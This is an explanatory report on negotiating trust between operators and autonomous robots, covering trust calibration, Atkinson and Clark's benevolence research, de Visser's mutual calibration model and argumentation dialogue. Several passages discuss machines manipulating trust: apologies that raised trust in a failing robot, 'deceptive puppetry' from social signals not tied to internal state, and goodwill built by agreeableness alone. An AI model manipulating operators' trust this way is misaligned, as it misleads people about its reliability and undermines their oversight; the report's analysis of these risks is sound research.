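# Negotiating Trust Between Humans and Autonomous Systems Through Dialogue

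## What does it mean to negotiate trust with a machine?

An autonomous system is a robot or software agent that chooses its own actions to reach a goal someone has given it. The operator is the person who assigns the task and is responsible for the result. Older automation carries out only the actions its designers programmed, whereas an autonomous system can respond to situations nobody anticipated. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) argue in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that this makes trust harder to understand between people and robots than between people and ordinary automation. The operator must decide whether to send a robot without being able to foresee exactly what it will do.

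Operators usually decide alone how much to trust a machine, based on their training, past experience and what the machine's display shows. Trust negotiation is a proposal, pursued by researchers including David Atkinson and Micah Clark, that the operator and the system should decide this through dialogue. The operator explains the task and the consequences of failure. The system reports how likely it is to succeed and what might go wrong. They agree on what the system will do by itself and when it must stop and ask, and either can revisit the agreement when conditions change.

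### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers on automation mostly take their definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is what the operator does, such as delegating a task, accepting an answer or leaving the autopilot engaged. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See mention that workload, the operator's self-confidence and lack of time also play a part. For example, someone may trust a system and intend to use it, but never get the chance to switch it on.

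Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust for a given task in given conditions, regardless of what the operator thinks.

An older definition comes from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They argue that a person acts on trust only if it outweighs the perceived risk of the situation. The literature often mixes up this definition with Lee and See's. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) treats the two as stages of one process, in which the attitude that Lee and See describe, set against perceived risk, produces the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe. Here "trust" means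 the attitude.

In their example, a driver may declare complete faith in a car navigation system's ability to find the best route at rush hour and then take the usual road anyway. What people say about robots can also differ from how they act, sometimes in the opposite direction. Lewis and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not affect whether they followed its advice. Questionnaire scores and behaviour are therefore evidence about different things, and an experiment that measures only one cannot settle a claim about the other.

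People can also rely on someone or something they hardly trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Company policy can similarly make operators rely on a machine they hardly trust, but it does not always work. Lewis and colleagues cite operators who found creative ways to disable devices they were required to use.

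The question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete, Mayer and colleagues write, until one adds "trust them to do what?" They trace trustworthiness to ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). They treat ability as specific to a domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important client. For machines, Lee and See substitute performance, process and purpose. For a robot that inspects buildings, performance covers how often it has climbed stairs without falling, process covers how it chooses its footholds, and purpose covers whether its designers meant it to climb stairs. An operator might sensibly ask about all three, but the evidence that anything beyond performance shapes trust is weaker. Lewis and colleagues note that it consists mostly of correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

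When a machine talks, it is even easier to mistake what users' trust in it is about. *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research* (Edwards and Sanoubari, 2019) brings together studies of conversational systems in which some users who raised trust doubted the system's competence, while others worried about what it did with their data. A dialogue that responds with an accuracy figure addresses only the concern about competence.

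### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, gave the field its terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the automation or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers make false alarms more likely when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. A detector for a very rare fault can correctly clear nearly every healthy machine and still raise mostly false alarms, so operators learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

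The accidents in Lee and See's review illustrate misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Disuse was less destructive in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

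Both failures suggest that more trust is not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust instead of only trying to raise it. Human factors researchers have pursued calibration since the 1980s.

### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. To state this exactly one has to reduce the attitude to a number, which loses something (feelings of ease or suspicion, for a start) but makes errors measurable. Let p be the true probability that the system succeeds at the task, and q the operator's estimate of that probability. Then, in the formulation of Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, with the symbols changed:

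- overtrust: q > p
- undertrust: q < p
- calibrated trust: q = p

Nobody's trust exactly equals a machine's trustworthiness, so a practical definition of calibrated trust needs a tolerance. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for tracking calibration while a person is using an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the human's trust. It counts the trust as calibrated if the difference, in either direction, is no larger than a threshold chosen by the designer. The threshold should be smaller where the risk is higher.

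A single match between the operator's estimate q and the robot's true chance of success p doesn't show that trust follows capability, because an operator who always answers 0.8 is perfectly calibrated whenever the true chance happens to be 0.8. Lee and See therefore add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the robot's chance of success falls from 0.95 to 0.30 and the operator's estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function and moment, so that the operator can trust the robot's camera but not its legs, or trust its legs on dry concrete but not on wet.

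It is hard in practice to find out whether trust is calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that this takes evidence of the system's performance that is independent of the operator's opinion. The study had no such evidence, so it asked users to judge whether their own trust matched the system. Their answers measure how confident they are in their calibration, and an operator who trusts the system too much may well be confident.

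### A damaged stairwell

In a hypothetical example, an operator must decide whether an inspection robot may descend a damaged stairwell unsupervised. A successful descent is worth 10 units to the operator. A failure, which leaves the robot broken on the stairs and the inspection undone, is worth −15. Driving the robot down by remote control is slow but safe, and worth 2.

If the robot succeeds with probability p, delegating the descent is worth 10p − 15(1 − p) on average, which comes to 25p − 15. Delegation pays if that is more than 2:

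10p − 15(1 − p) > 2, so 25p > 17, so p > 0.68.

The operator does not know p, so they act on their estimate of it, q, and delegate when q is above 0.68. An error in trust does harm only when p and q are on opposite sides of 0.68. In each row below, q differs from p by exactly 0.15.

| True chance of success (p) | Operator's estimate (q) | Operator's choice | Average result | Loss against the better choice |
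| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | delegate | 5 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | delegate | 0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | remote control | 2 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | remote control | 2 | 0 |

Two of these errors cause no loss. When an error puts the estimate on the opposite side of 0.68 from p, the average loss is 25 times the distance between p and 0.68, so it depends on p and hardly at all on the size of the error. With p at 0.60, an operator who believes 0.70 loses as much as one who believes 0.99. A fixed tolerance around p misses this because it would treat all four rows alike.

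Okamura and Yamada reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Because an experimenter cannot observe q directly, they redefine overtrust as the operator believing the machine is better at the task when the operator is actually better. Their line is therefore the operator's own chance of success, and an experimenter can tell which side of it the operator's belief is on from whether the operator relies on the machine. In the stairwell, the line also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for failure were 40 instead of 15, the line would rise to 0.84.

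An operator can also misjudge the threshold. Wisniewski and colleagues note that a person with an accurate view of a machine can still rely on it wrongly because they misjudge the alternative. Suppose the operator correctly puts the robot's chance at 0.60 but, having little confidence in their own driving, values remote control at −3 when it is worth 2. The threshold they act on drops to 0.48, so they send the robot, which is a bad decision even though their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. It is less certain how much self-confidence affects reliance in practice. Lewis and colleagues report one comparison in which the gap between trust and self-confidence was the only predictor of reliance on automation. They also report that an earlier finding, that people switch to automation when trust exceeds self-confidence, did not recur in a later study with a higher level of automation.

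Some writers doubt that there is a right amount of trust to match. *Between map and maze*, a review of how publications on healthcare AI treat trust, finds that 11 of 82 papers discuss overtrust and undertrust, and observes that these terms imply a universal standard for how much trust a system should get. In the stairwell example, this objection seems half right. Once the task and conditions are specified, the robot's chance of getting down the stairs does not depend on anyone's values. But how high that chance must be before the operator should let go depends on the numbers the operator chose (10, 15 and 2), and another operator could reasonably choose different ones.

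### What makes an exchange a negotiation

Dialogue can help here in a way that a better gauge could not, because it lets information pass in both directions. The robot may have information about p that the operator lacks, such as a worn joint, and the operator knows the stakes, which the robot cannot sense. From here on, trust negotiation means a two-way exchange in which the operator and system settle what the operator delegates and on what conditions, and can later revise those terms.

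In a negotiation, both parties contribute something that can alter the result. The model of Mayer and colleagues covers trust in one direction only, from a truster to a trustee, as they acknowledge. In a negotiation, the system also needs to estimate how far it can rely on the operator, for instance to answer a call for help within a minute. The parties exchange claims and evidence for them, such as a log of earlier descents or a picture of the cracked third step. They can change the terms, including the level of autonomy, which is how much the system may decide and do without the operator's approval. They can also revise the outcome. If the robot finds water on the lower flight, the permission it received at the top lapses or is discussed again.

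Changing the terms of delegation can make it worthwhile even when the operator's opinion of the robot stays the same. Suppose p is 0.60 and the operator, rightly, will not delegate. The parties then agree that the robot will halt and call as soon as a step shifts under it, which reduces the loss from a failure from 15 to 5 without changing p. Delegation is now the better choice if 10p − 5(1 − p) > 2, that is, if p is above about 0.47. At 0.60, sending the robot is worth 4 on average, compared with 2 for remote control. A work agreement is a rule of this kind, which sets out who does what and when the system must ask, report or stop.

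Persuasion, by contrast, works on q alone and can succeed whatever p is. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) demonstrate this in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*. Their online participants played ten rounds of a simulated search-and-rescue game with a robot partner. In each round, they decided whether to add the robot's findings to the team's score before seeing its results. One robot gained points in every round, but after the third it warned that it would not identify targets accurately, and the number of people accepting its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another robot lost points in every round, but it apologised and promised to do better, and acceptance rose from 10 to 18. In both cases, the messages made people's trust match the robot's performance less closely. A study that recorded only whether trust rose after an apology would have counted the second robot as a success.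 The results are preliminary, the groups were small, and participants began to ignore the messages after about two rounds.

A status display has the opposite limitation, because it can be accurate without changing what people do. Okamura and Yamada had 116 people inspect simulated road images for potholes, either by hand or with a drone's automatic inspection. Bad weather cut the automatic inspection's reliability from 90% to 50%. The experimenters had designed the images so that people working by hand would be right more than 75% of the time. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability, but overtrusting participants who had only this indicator did not change their choices. A display also cannot take input from the operator, so it cannot show whether 50% reliability is good enough for the task.

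Computer security uses the phrase in an unrelated sense. In "automated trust negotiation", two programs with no prior relationship exchange digital credentials, such as a signed certificate that the holder works at a certain hospital. Each releases its more sensitive credentials only after the other has presented enough of its own. The procedure establishes who is asking and what they are entitled to, but not whether they are competent.

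Researchers can study how people negotiate trust with a machine before anyone has built a machine able to do it. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person types the machine's messages or steers its movements, while the participant typically believes the system is acting by itself. Researchers can use such a study to learn how operators respond to a robot that describes its limits frankly, but not whether a robot could do so, because the knowledge of those limits comes from the hidden person.

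## Who proposed it, and what did they ask of the machine?

David Atkinson worked on artificial intelligence for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before he joined the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. From April 2012 to April 2015, the US Air Force funded him to study what makes people trust autonomous systems. With his colleague Micah Clark, he tried to work out what a machine would have to know, show and say for an operator to judge it correctly. Their programme mostly covers the machine's side of the exchange. A second group, around Ewart de Visser of the US Air Force Academy, later described how the human and the machine might change their terms as trust grows or shrinks.

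### Why testing is not enough

At a review of an Air Force research programme in June 2011, participants asked how anyone could trust a machine built to handle unforeseen situations when nobody could validate it in advance. About 40 experts met in Ocala, Florida, in early 2012 to discuss the problem. The paper on that workshop, reprinted in Atkinson's *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (2015), gives two reasons why ordinary certification falls short.

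Testing an autonomous system is difficult for two reasons. First, the system can be in too many states to check. A machine whose behaviour depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a tester who checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all. Second, the system learns and adapts among other agents that also adapt, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in service.

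The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, interviewed Atkinson in 2014 for *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*. He says that engineers use testing and formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification) to find flaws in design and implementation. These methods help show that a system behaves as its designers intended, which is only part of what an operator wants to know.

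His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can test an autonomous system in every state it may reach, so some doubt about it remains when it goes into service.
2. The operator therefore has to decide during the work itself whether to rely on it.
3. People constantly make such decisions about one another, and evolution has made them reasonably good at it. They infer a person's abilities and intentions from what that person says and does.
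4. If engineers can work out what evidence this judgement uses, and build machines that supply it, operators can judge machines in the same way.

Atkinson told MIRI that the fourth step contains "two big ifs". He does not discuss there a further gap, which is that a machine's account of itself comes from software that nobody can test in every state either. If the robot at the top of the damaged stairwell reports that its left knee is sound, the operator is relying on a diagnostic program as well as the knee. Such reports cannot replace testing, but they can still usefully supplement it, because a program that checks a joint may be far simpler than the one that plans a descent, and so easier to test.

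### What the operator has to believe

Atkinson and Clark (2013), in *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, start from a social model of trust in which an agent delegates because of what it believes about the other party, the task and the situation. The agent may withdraw the delegation if those beliefs change. They call a group of related beliefs a belief structure because the beliefs depend on one another and sometimes conflict. Their work centers on four such structures, drawn from earlier research on trust in people and in automation.

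| Group | What the operator believes about the system | Examples from Atkinson and Clark's list of qualities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | It has the knowledge and skill for this task | It achieves the desired result; it recognises gaps in its knowledge and tries to fill them |
| Predictability | Its actions are consistent enough to forecast | It behaves as expected; it carries out orders |
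| Openness | The operator can find out what it is doing and how it works | It is easy to inspect; it communicates truthfully and fully |
| Safety | The risk of physical, financial or social harm is acceptable | Its mistakes cause no harm; it fails gracefully and recovers promptly |

The Air Force project took its title from the fifth belief, benevolence, which Atkinson breaks down into several others. To see a machine as benevolent, a person must believe that it is concerned for their needs, has nothing to gain by exploiting their dependence, and hides no ill will. They must also believe that it is competent to help and will still intend to help when circumstances change. The belief is stronger if the machine also seems to have attitudes similar to the person's or to act against its own interests, but these impressions are not enough to create it.

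The practical reason for studying benevolence was rescue work. Frightened disaster victims sometimes refuse to cooperate with a human rescuer they do not trust, and in 2014 Atkinson said that nobody knew whether they would follow a robot. But an operator sending a robot down a stairwell probably needs to know much more about how well its legs work than about its benevolence.

Choice is a particular difficulty because people think less of help that someone was compelled to give. Atkinson told MIRI that people presume a human helper was free to choose, then look for reasons to doubt it, such as orders or professional duty. They presume that a machine had no choice because they believe it only follows its program. Some studies suggest that people start to see a machine as making choices when its behaviour is complex and somewhat unpredictable. If so, the unpredictability that helps people believe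 a machine is benevolent also makes it harder for them to believe it is predictable.

### What the machine has to do

Atkinson and Clark list four abilities that a machine would need:

- It can represent what another party believes, separately from what it believes itself. Psychologists call this a theory of mind.
- It has models accurate enough to anticipate how its actions will affect the trust between them.
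- It uses those models when it reasons and plans.
- It learns from experience with each person, and treats its relationship with one operator as distinct from its relationship with another.

In the stairwell, the first ability lets the robot recognize that its knee is worn but the operator believes it is sound. The second lets it predict that the operator will trust it too much if it says nothing, and may trust it too little for weeks if it then falls. The third leads it to mention the knee before the descent. The fourth lets it recall that this operator ignored a vague warning last time and acted on a precise one.

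Atkinson and Clark thought these requirements were ambitious but by no means impossible. They planned a prototype based on ViewGen, a scheme for storing beliefs inside nested viewpoints. One viewpoint would hold the robot's beliefs about the stairs, and another its beliefs about the operator's beliefs about the stairs. ViewGen assumes that the other party shares a belief unless there is reason to think otherwise, so the system doesn't have to store every belief twice. ViewGen uses the same methods of inference for everyone, but their robot would use sound rules to reason about its own beliefs and psychological models that include human biases to reason about the operator's. For example, the robot should know that people tend to put too much weight on a recent failure, but it has no reason to do so itself.

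Atkinson also wanted to turn the beliefs into engineering requirements. He gave MIRI an example that starts from the belief that a machine has "no hidden ill will", and from which he derived a chain of duties:

- *Function:* the system provides information to its user.
- *Interface:* it volunteers information, starting the communication itself when something matters to people.
- *Design constraint:* it discloses any disposition of its own that could harm a person's interests.
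- *Performance:* it recognises when its behaviour could harm a person's interests.

The robot has to meet the last duty to meet the others, because it cannot disclose a harmful tendency it cannot detect. For example, if the stairwell robot moves faster when its battery is low, the disclosure requirement means it has to know that it does this, expect the battery to run low on the way down, and understand that the operator would prefer a slow inspection to a broken robot. It cannot learn that preference from its own sensors, so the operator has to supply it, although Atkinson's example requirements are all addressed to the machine.

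He warned that it was very premature to claim that the requirements were good or complete, and said that the project covered what a machine should do but not how it would do it. He also insisted that a good requirement must be verifiable, a standard the project did not meet. Atkinson reports that his team linked part of the belief structure for benevolence to internal states of an autonomous system, but found that devising ways to measure those states was "too difficult to complete". Without such measurements, an engineer can write "the system shall disclose harmful dispositions" into a contract but cannot check whether the system complies.

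The requirements would lower trust as often as they raised it. Atkinson told MIRI that excessive trust is the biggest challenge in many applications, and he expected the problem to grow. The machine is meant to report its defects without being asked so that the operator relies on it neither too much nor too little.

### What the survey found

Atkinson and Clark began with informal interviews. A doctor and a surgical technician familiar with robotic surgical tools said predictability and competence mattered most. A specialist from the car industry preferred "small, transparent competencies", which would let manufacturers introduce autonomy step by step.

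The researchers then ran an online survey for people who develop autonomous systems or help decide on their use. Of 38 people sampled, 31 gave valid responses. They first rated how important each of 28 qualities was in a good autonomous agent. Then they chose between a human and a machine in six imaginary situations: a taxi from the airport, the investment of a relative's estate, shoulder surgery, the care of an elderly mother, the response to a chemical spill and the command of a damaged boat. In the surgical case, they chose between the respected surgeon on duty, who had no experience with the operation, and a robot built to perform it without human intervention. Participants could also answer "either", which the researchers counted as accepting the machine.

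Participants rated it most important that the agent does no harm, can achieve the desired result and makes only harmless mistakes. None of these three ratings correlated significantly with the choice in any scenario. Atkinson suggests that the beliefs people apply in a hard decision may differ from the ones that come to mind when they are asked in the abstract. Another possible explanation is that if nearly everyone calls safety very important, the ratings hardly vary and so cannot predict the choice. With 31 participants, a correlation also has to reach about 0.36 to be significant.

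Other qualities did correlate with choices, but which ones varied by scenario. Atkinson concludes that the importance of a quality depends on the situation. This may well be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. With 28 qualities and six scenarios, there were 168 correlations to test. Nine were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about eight. Three passed a stricter 2% level, which is also about what chance would produce. The findings on personality look only slightly better. Extraversion, conscientiousness and tolerance of risk each predicted choices in at least one scenario, but the six significant results come from at least 66 correlations. For one of the six, a link between liking innovation and choosing the robotic trader, the text and the table give opposite directions.

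The results on risk and benefit are much firmer. Participants who saw more benefit in the machine chose it more often in four of the six scenarios, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.63. Those who saw more risk chose it less often in four scenarios, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.55. Eight of the 12 correlations were significant, far more than expected by chance. This fits the stairwell example, where the stakes affect the right choice. It suggests that a machine should discuss what the operator stands to gain and lose, as well as its own qualities. However, participants rated the risk and benefit after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice.

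After each choice, participants also rated the four groups of qualities. Competence and safety received the highest averages in every scenario, and openness the lowest in five of the six. An operator who wants competence above all can still need openness to find out whether the machine is competent, so these ratings don't necessarily count against a proposal built on conversation.

The survey provides no evidence about calibration, because participants could not learn how good the imaginary machines were. Atkinson and Clark state that they did not set out to assess whether anyone's beliefs were well founded. The survey also does not fully support the final report's claim that qualities which matter in trust between people also apply to machines. Participants rated machines on a list drawn largely from research on people, but nobody asked them to rate a human taxi driver or surgeon on the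 same list, so the machine ratings cannot be compared with ratings of people.

### The burning warehouse

The project's second experiment was more ambitious. Atkinson and Clark had developed a Human Social Interface, their term for a specification of how a machine should use the signals by which people judge each other. It covers the assumptions each party makes about the other, the available signals (such as words or how close to stand), and rules for when to use a signal and how it should change each party's state of mind. Their software prototype used it to control a simulated robot, keeping the robot's social behaviour separate from its work so that neither would interfere with the other.

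They planned to test it in Second Life, an online virtual world. Each participant would enter a warehouse to look for a briefcase. Soon after the participant picked it up, an alarm would sound, followed by an explosion, and burning debris would block the way back. The participant would then meet a robot. Only one exit worked, and a person was unlikely to find it without help.

The robot would come in four versions. It would be either a firefighting robot, whose job suited the emergency, or a cleaning robot, whose job did not, and the instructions would describe it as either pre-programmed or able to choose among many actions. A control group would learn nothing about the robot beforehand and would meet one that ignored them. Afterwards, participants would rate the robot's trustworthiness and benevolence and answer questions such as whether it had anything to gain by helping them.

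The trials were to include 260 participants. They were still incomplete when the funding ended, and Atkinson gives no results from them, so it remained unclear whether people are more willing to follow a robot they see as benevolent.

Even a finished study would have answered only part of what an operator needs to know. The experimenters fixed the range of the robot's behaviour in advance in every version, including the one they described as choosing for itself. They could have learned what makes people see a machine as benevolent, but not how to tell whether it is. The robot also understood only very simple phrases, which left little room for negotiation.

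### Do judgements about people work on machines?

Atkinson and Clark's premise is that people apply their social judgement to machines and that this judgement gives good answers. They cite a good deal of research for the first claim, including experiments in which people treated computers as social actors and studies in which people attributed mental states to technology. None of it supports the second claim. If people readily judge machines as they judge each other, and they judge wrongly, they are worse off than if they had never tried.

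One of the researchers' own interviews shows how this can go wrong. NASA's Robonaut is a humanoid robot designed to assist astronauts, who told the researchers that they cared most about safety and predictability. But its developers said the astronauts distrusted the robot until it was dressed in a spacesuit, and they credited the change to its similarity to the astronauts. If the developers were right, the astronauts trusted the robot more even though the suit made it no more likely to succeed. The story is second-hand and comes from an informal interview, but an interface designer could exploit the bias it describes.

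People also judge machines differently from other people in some respects. Atkinson and Clark's survey paper cites research on how people react to errors in arithmetic. Observers who see a person make a mistake still expect that person's later calculations to be reliable, but after a machine makes one, they lose confidence in all its future answers. This can be reasonable, because a software fault repeats itself in a way that a slip of attention does not. Because of this difference, engineers cannot assume that a theory of trust between people will predict how operators respond to machines.

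Atkinson and Clark raise the main objection themselves. People can guess what is going on in each other's minds because they have much in common, including their senses, their biology and the experience of living in a society. An autonomous agent shares none of this, however human it looks or sounds. A colleague who hesitates at the top of a staircase is probably unsure of his footing, but a robot that does the same may be waiting for a wireless connection. The shortcuts that work well between people are therefore "likely to lead us astray" with machines, and Atkinson and Clark expect miscommunication and misplaced reliance to follow.

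As a remedy, they propose what they call honest signals, which reliably indicate the machine's internal state. The robot should hesitate or sound doubtful when, and only when, its own estimate of success is low. They warn that without this link between signal and state, the social interface becomes a means of "arbitrary manipulation" and the machine's trustworthy manner becomes "dangerous and deceptive puppetry".

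The project produced software that could send social signals, but it did not find a way to measure the internal states that would make those signals honest. The problem is worse for benevolence than for competence, because an engineer can check a claim of competence against a record of past descents, but it is unclear what record would confirm that a robot is concerned for someone's welfare.

A narrower version of the proposal avoids most of the objection. Operators can use the beliefs as a list of questions: can the machine do this, what will it do, what could go wrong, and how would I know? The machine can answer with evidence such as failure rates, sensor readings and the conditions in which engineers have tested it. Operators would not need to be good at reading a robot's manner, but they would need to make sense of figures and test records, which a tired operator under pressure may not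 do well.

### Changing the terms as trust changes

Negotiation also depends on what the parties do with the evidence they receive, which Atkinson and Clark discuss less. De Visser's group published a model of this in 2020. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) restate it as part of a wider programme in which human and machine continually adapt to each other. They define trust as a continuous process of setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations. This definition is closer to what this report calls reliance, and it suits a model concerned mainly with what the parties agree to do.

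The model centres on relationship equity, the running balance of benefits and burdens that two parties have exchanged over repeated work together. Social and emotional acts count as well as practical ones. The stairwell robot would raise the balance by warning the operator about a loose rail and lower it by dropping a camera. The balance influences whether the two prefer to work through informal, unspoken understandings or formal, explicit work agreements. Presumably a high balance favours the informal kind.

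Passive calibration is the part of the model in which neither party tries to change the other's trust. Each party predicts how trustworthy the other is and weighs the risk of working together under the present agreements. It then settles on a stance, and may propose a formal agreement to reduce the risk or relax one that seems unnecessary. After the next task, each party checks its prediction against what happened and corrects it. Suppose the robot must call the operator at every landing. After ten clean descents, the operator drops the rule. On the eleventh, the robot slips on a wet step, and the operator realizes they had overestimated its trustworthiness and restores the rule for wet stairs only.

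Active calibration begins when a party realises that it can affect the other's trust and deliberately tries to do so. For example, a robot might tell its operator not to rely on it in the wet, to lower expectations before a failure, or explain a fall afterwards to try to repair trust. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that a party can also use this awareness to hamper calibration. They claim that the process benefits the team, but they assume that its members are benevolent and sincere, so the model depends on the honesty that Atkinson and Clark could not measure.

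Relationship equity carries a risk, because a machine can build it up by being agreeable without getting better at its job. Goodwill therefore justifies relaxing an agreement only to the extent that it reflects how the robot has performed. The robot on the stairs, for example, was worth sending only because it had agreed to halt and call when a step shifted. If the operator drops that agreement after a month of pleasant cooperation, remote control becomes the better choice again, because the robot's chance of success has not improved.

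The 2023 paper describes three studies of how people form or adjust trust. The most relevant one shows how hard it is to attach trust to the right machine. About 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets automatically, and the participants could check an image before accepting a drone's answer. All four drones were always right for half the participants, but one drone was right only 70% of the time for the rest. Some participants in each group also received information about each drone's performance.

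Participants without the information checked all the drones at about the same rate. Those who knew which drone was faulty checked it more than the others, as they should. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than informed participants whose drones were all perfect. The faulty drone had reduced trust in the good ones, even though participants had accurate information about each. De Visser and colleagues report that combining this information with training produced the best checking behaviour.

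In another study, participants questioned a robot or a web program that gave moral advice. They rated it as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it, and they criticized it for being unable to justify its judgements. The third study recorded brain activity while people watched an algorithm at work, and found signals that differed between a reliable algorithm and an unreliable one.

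None of the three measured relationship equity or let the parties change a work agreement, so the parts of the model closest to negotiation remain untested in that paper. To test them, researchers would have to follow the same people and machines through many tasks and record the terms agreed for each task and the machine's actual success rate. If the terms loosened as readily after friendly exchanges as after successful tasks, relationship equity would be a source of overtrust.

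## How does a negotiation run, turn by turn?

Robots asked their operators for help well before anyone proposed negotiating trust with them. *Collaborative Control* (1999), by Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur, describes a scheme for teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot from a distance. The person usually gives the orders, but in this scheme the robot works as a peer and makes requests of the person. It treats the answers much as it treats sensor readings, as useful information that may be wrong. The inspection robot on the damaged stairs, for example, might send a picture of a dark patch and ask whether it is water.

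The group then studied how people worked with such a robot. *Robot, Asker of Questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) reports that the dialogue helped users understand the problems the robot ran into, but that human help was limited and had to be managed carefully.

The stairwell example can show what that management involves. Suppose the dark patch is water with probability 0.3 and otherwise a shadow. The descent succeeds with probability 0.4 if it is water and 0.9 if it is a shadow, which makes 0.75 overall. That is above the threshold of 0.68, so without an answer the operator would send the robot, for an average result of 3.75. If the operator can tell water from shadow, they will drive by remote control when it is water (worth 2) and send the robot when it is a shadow (worth 7.5):

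0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 7.5 = 5.85

The answer is therefore worth 2.1 units, and the robot should ask only if the interruption burdens the operator by less than that. If the operator reads such pictures correctly only four times in five, the answer is worth about 0.9 units. So the robot needs a rough estimate of the operator's accuracy to decide whether to ask.

Interruptions become more disruptive as the number of robots grows. In *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (2003), Fong, Thorpe and Baur observe that performance deteriorates when one operator has to divide their attention among several robots, and they propose dialogue to help operators cope. But dialogue could also make performance worse if every robot asks a question whenever it is unsure.

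### Rules for disagreeing

Asking for help is simpler than disagreeing. In *A Case for Argumentation to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sklar, Azhar and colleagues point out that an ordinary robot can report that it has failed but cannot discuss why. If it has reason to expect a failure, it also cannot explain this before it starts. They propose argumentation-based dialogue, a method from logic and artificial intelligence with fixed rules about what each party may say and when.

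The robot keeps four collections of statements:

- what it believes about itself and its surroundings
- what it believes the human believes
- its own commitment store, a public record of what it has said in the dialogue
- the human's commitment store, a record of what the human has said

The robot cannot observe the human's beliefs, so it infers them from the human's commitment store. *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making in a human-robot team* (2016) describes the version that Azhar and Sklar later built. For this version, they assume that the human tells the truth, and acknowledge that this limits the system's use in the real world. The commitment stores change after every utterance, but the robot revises its beliefs only when a dialogue ends. It can therefore repeat or query something the human has said without accepting it as true.

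The basic moves are to assert a statement, question whether it is true, challenge the other party to support it, or accept it. A party may assert only what it can support with an argument. An argument is a pair (S, c), where c is the conclusion and S is a set of supporting statements. S must be consistent, imply c, and contain only statements needed to imply c. The robot might conclude that a descent is likely to fail (c) because its knee is worn, the third step is cracked, and robots with worn knees usually fall on cracked steps (S).

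An argument rebuts another if their conclusions contradict each other, as when the operator concludes from last month's record that the descent is likely to succeed. It undermines another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's supporting statements, for instance if a mechanic's report shows that the knee is sound. (Azhar and Sklar's 2016 article swaps these two names.) After a rebuttal, the operator has to weigh two opposed conclusions, whereas an undermining argument identifies a specific fact they can check.

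A program inside the robot, called ArgTrust, looks for evidence for and against a conclusion and returns a verdict of accept, reject or undecided. When the robot or the human challenges a claim, the other must give reasons for it. The challenger can then accept those reasons or challenge any of them. Neither party may repeat a move, so the dialogue has to end, but it may end in a stalemate. If it does, Azhar and Sklar's robot follows the human's plan, partly because the law holds a human responsible for what the robot does.

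Which type of dialogue the two parties need depends on what they disagree about or don't know. Sklar and colleagues describe five types:

| Type of dialogue | When it is useful | Example from the stairwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks an answer that the other probably has | The robot asks whether the dark patch is water |
| Inquiry | Neither party knows the answer | They combine a floor plan and a picture to work out where a door leads |
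| Persuasion | The parties hold opposite beliefs | The robot tries to convince the operator that its knee is worn |
| Deliberation | The parties must choose an action | They decide which flight to inspect first |
| Negotiation | The parties must divide up the work | The robot offers to halt if the operator will check its pictures |

A negotiation opens with a request. The other party can accept it, refuse it, challenge it or answer with a conditional promise of the form "if you do this, I will do that". In Sklar and colleagues' example, a robot with poor vision is hunting for treasure and asks the human to analyse a picture. The human has no picture yet, so she promises to analyse one if the robot supplies it. The robot accepts, and both now have a task. When they then discuss where to search, the human prefers a different region from the one the robot proposed. The robot suspends that discussion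 and opens an information-seeking dialogue to find out why.

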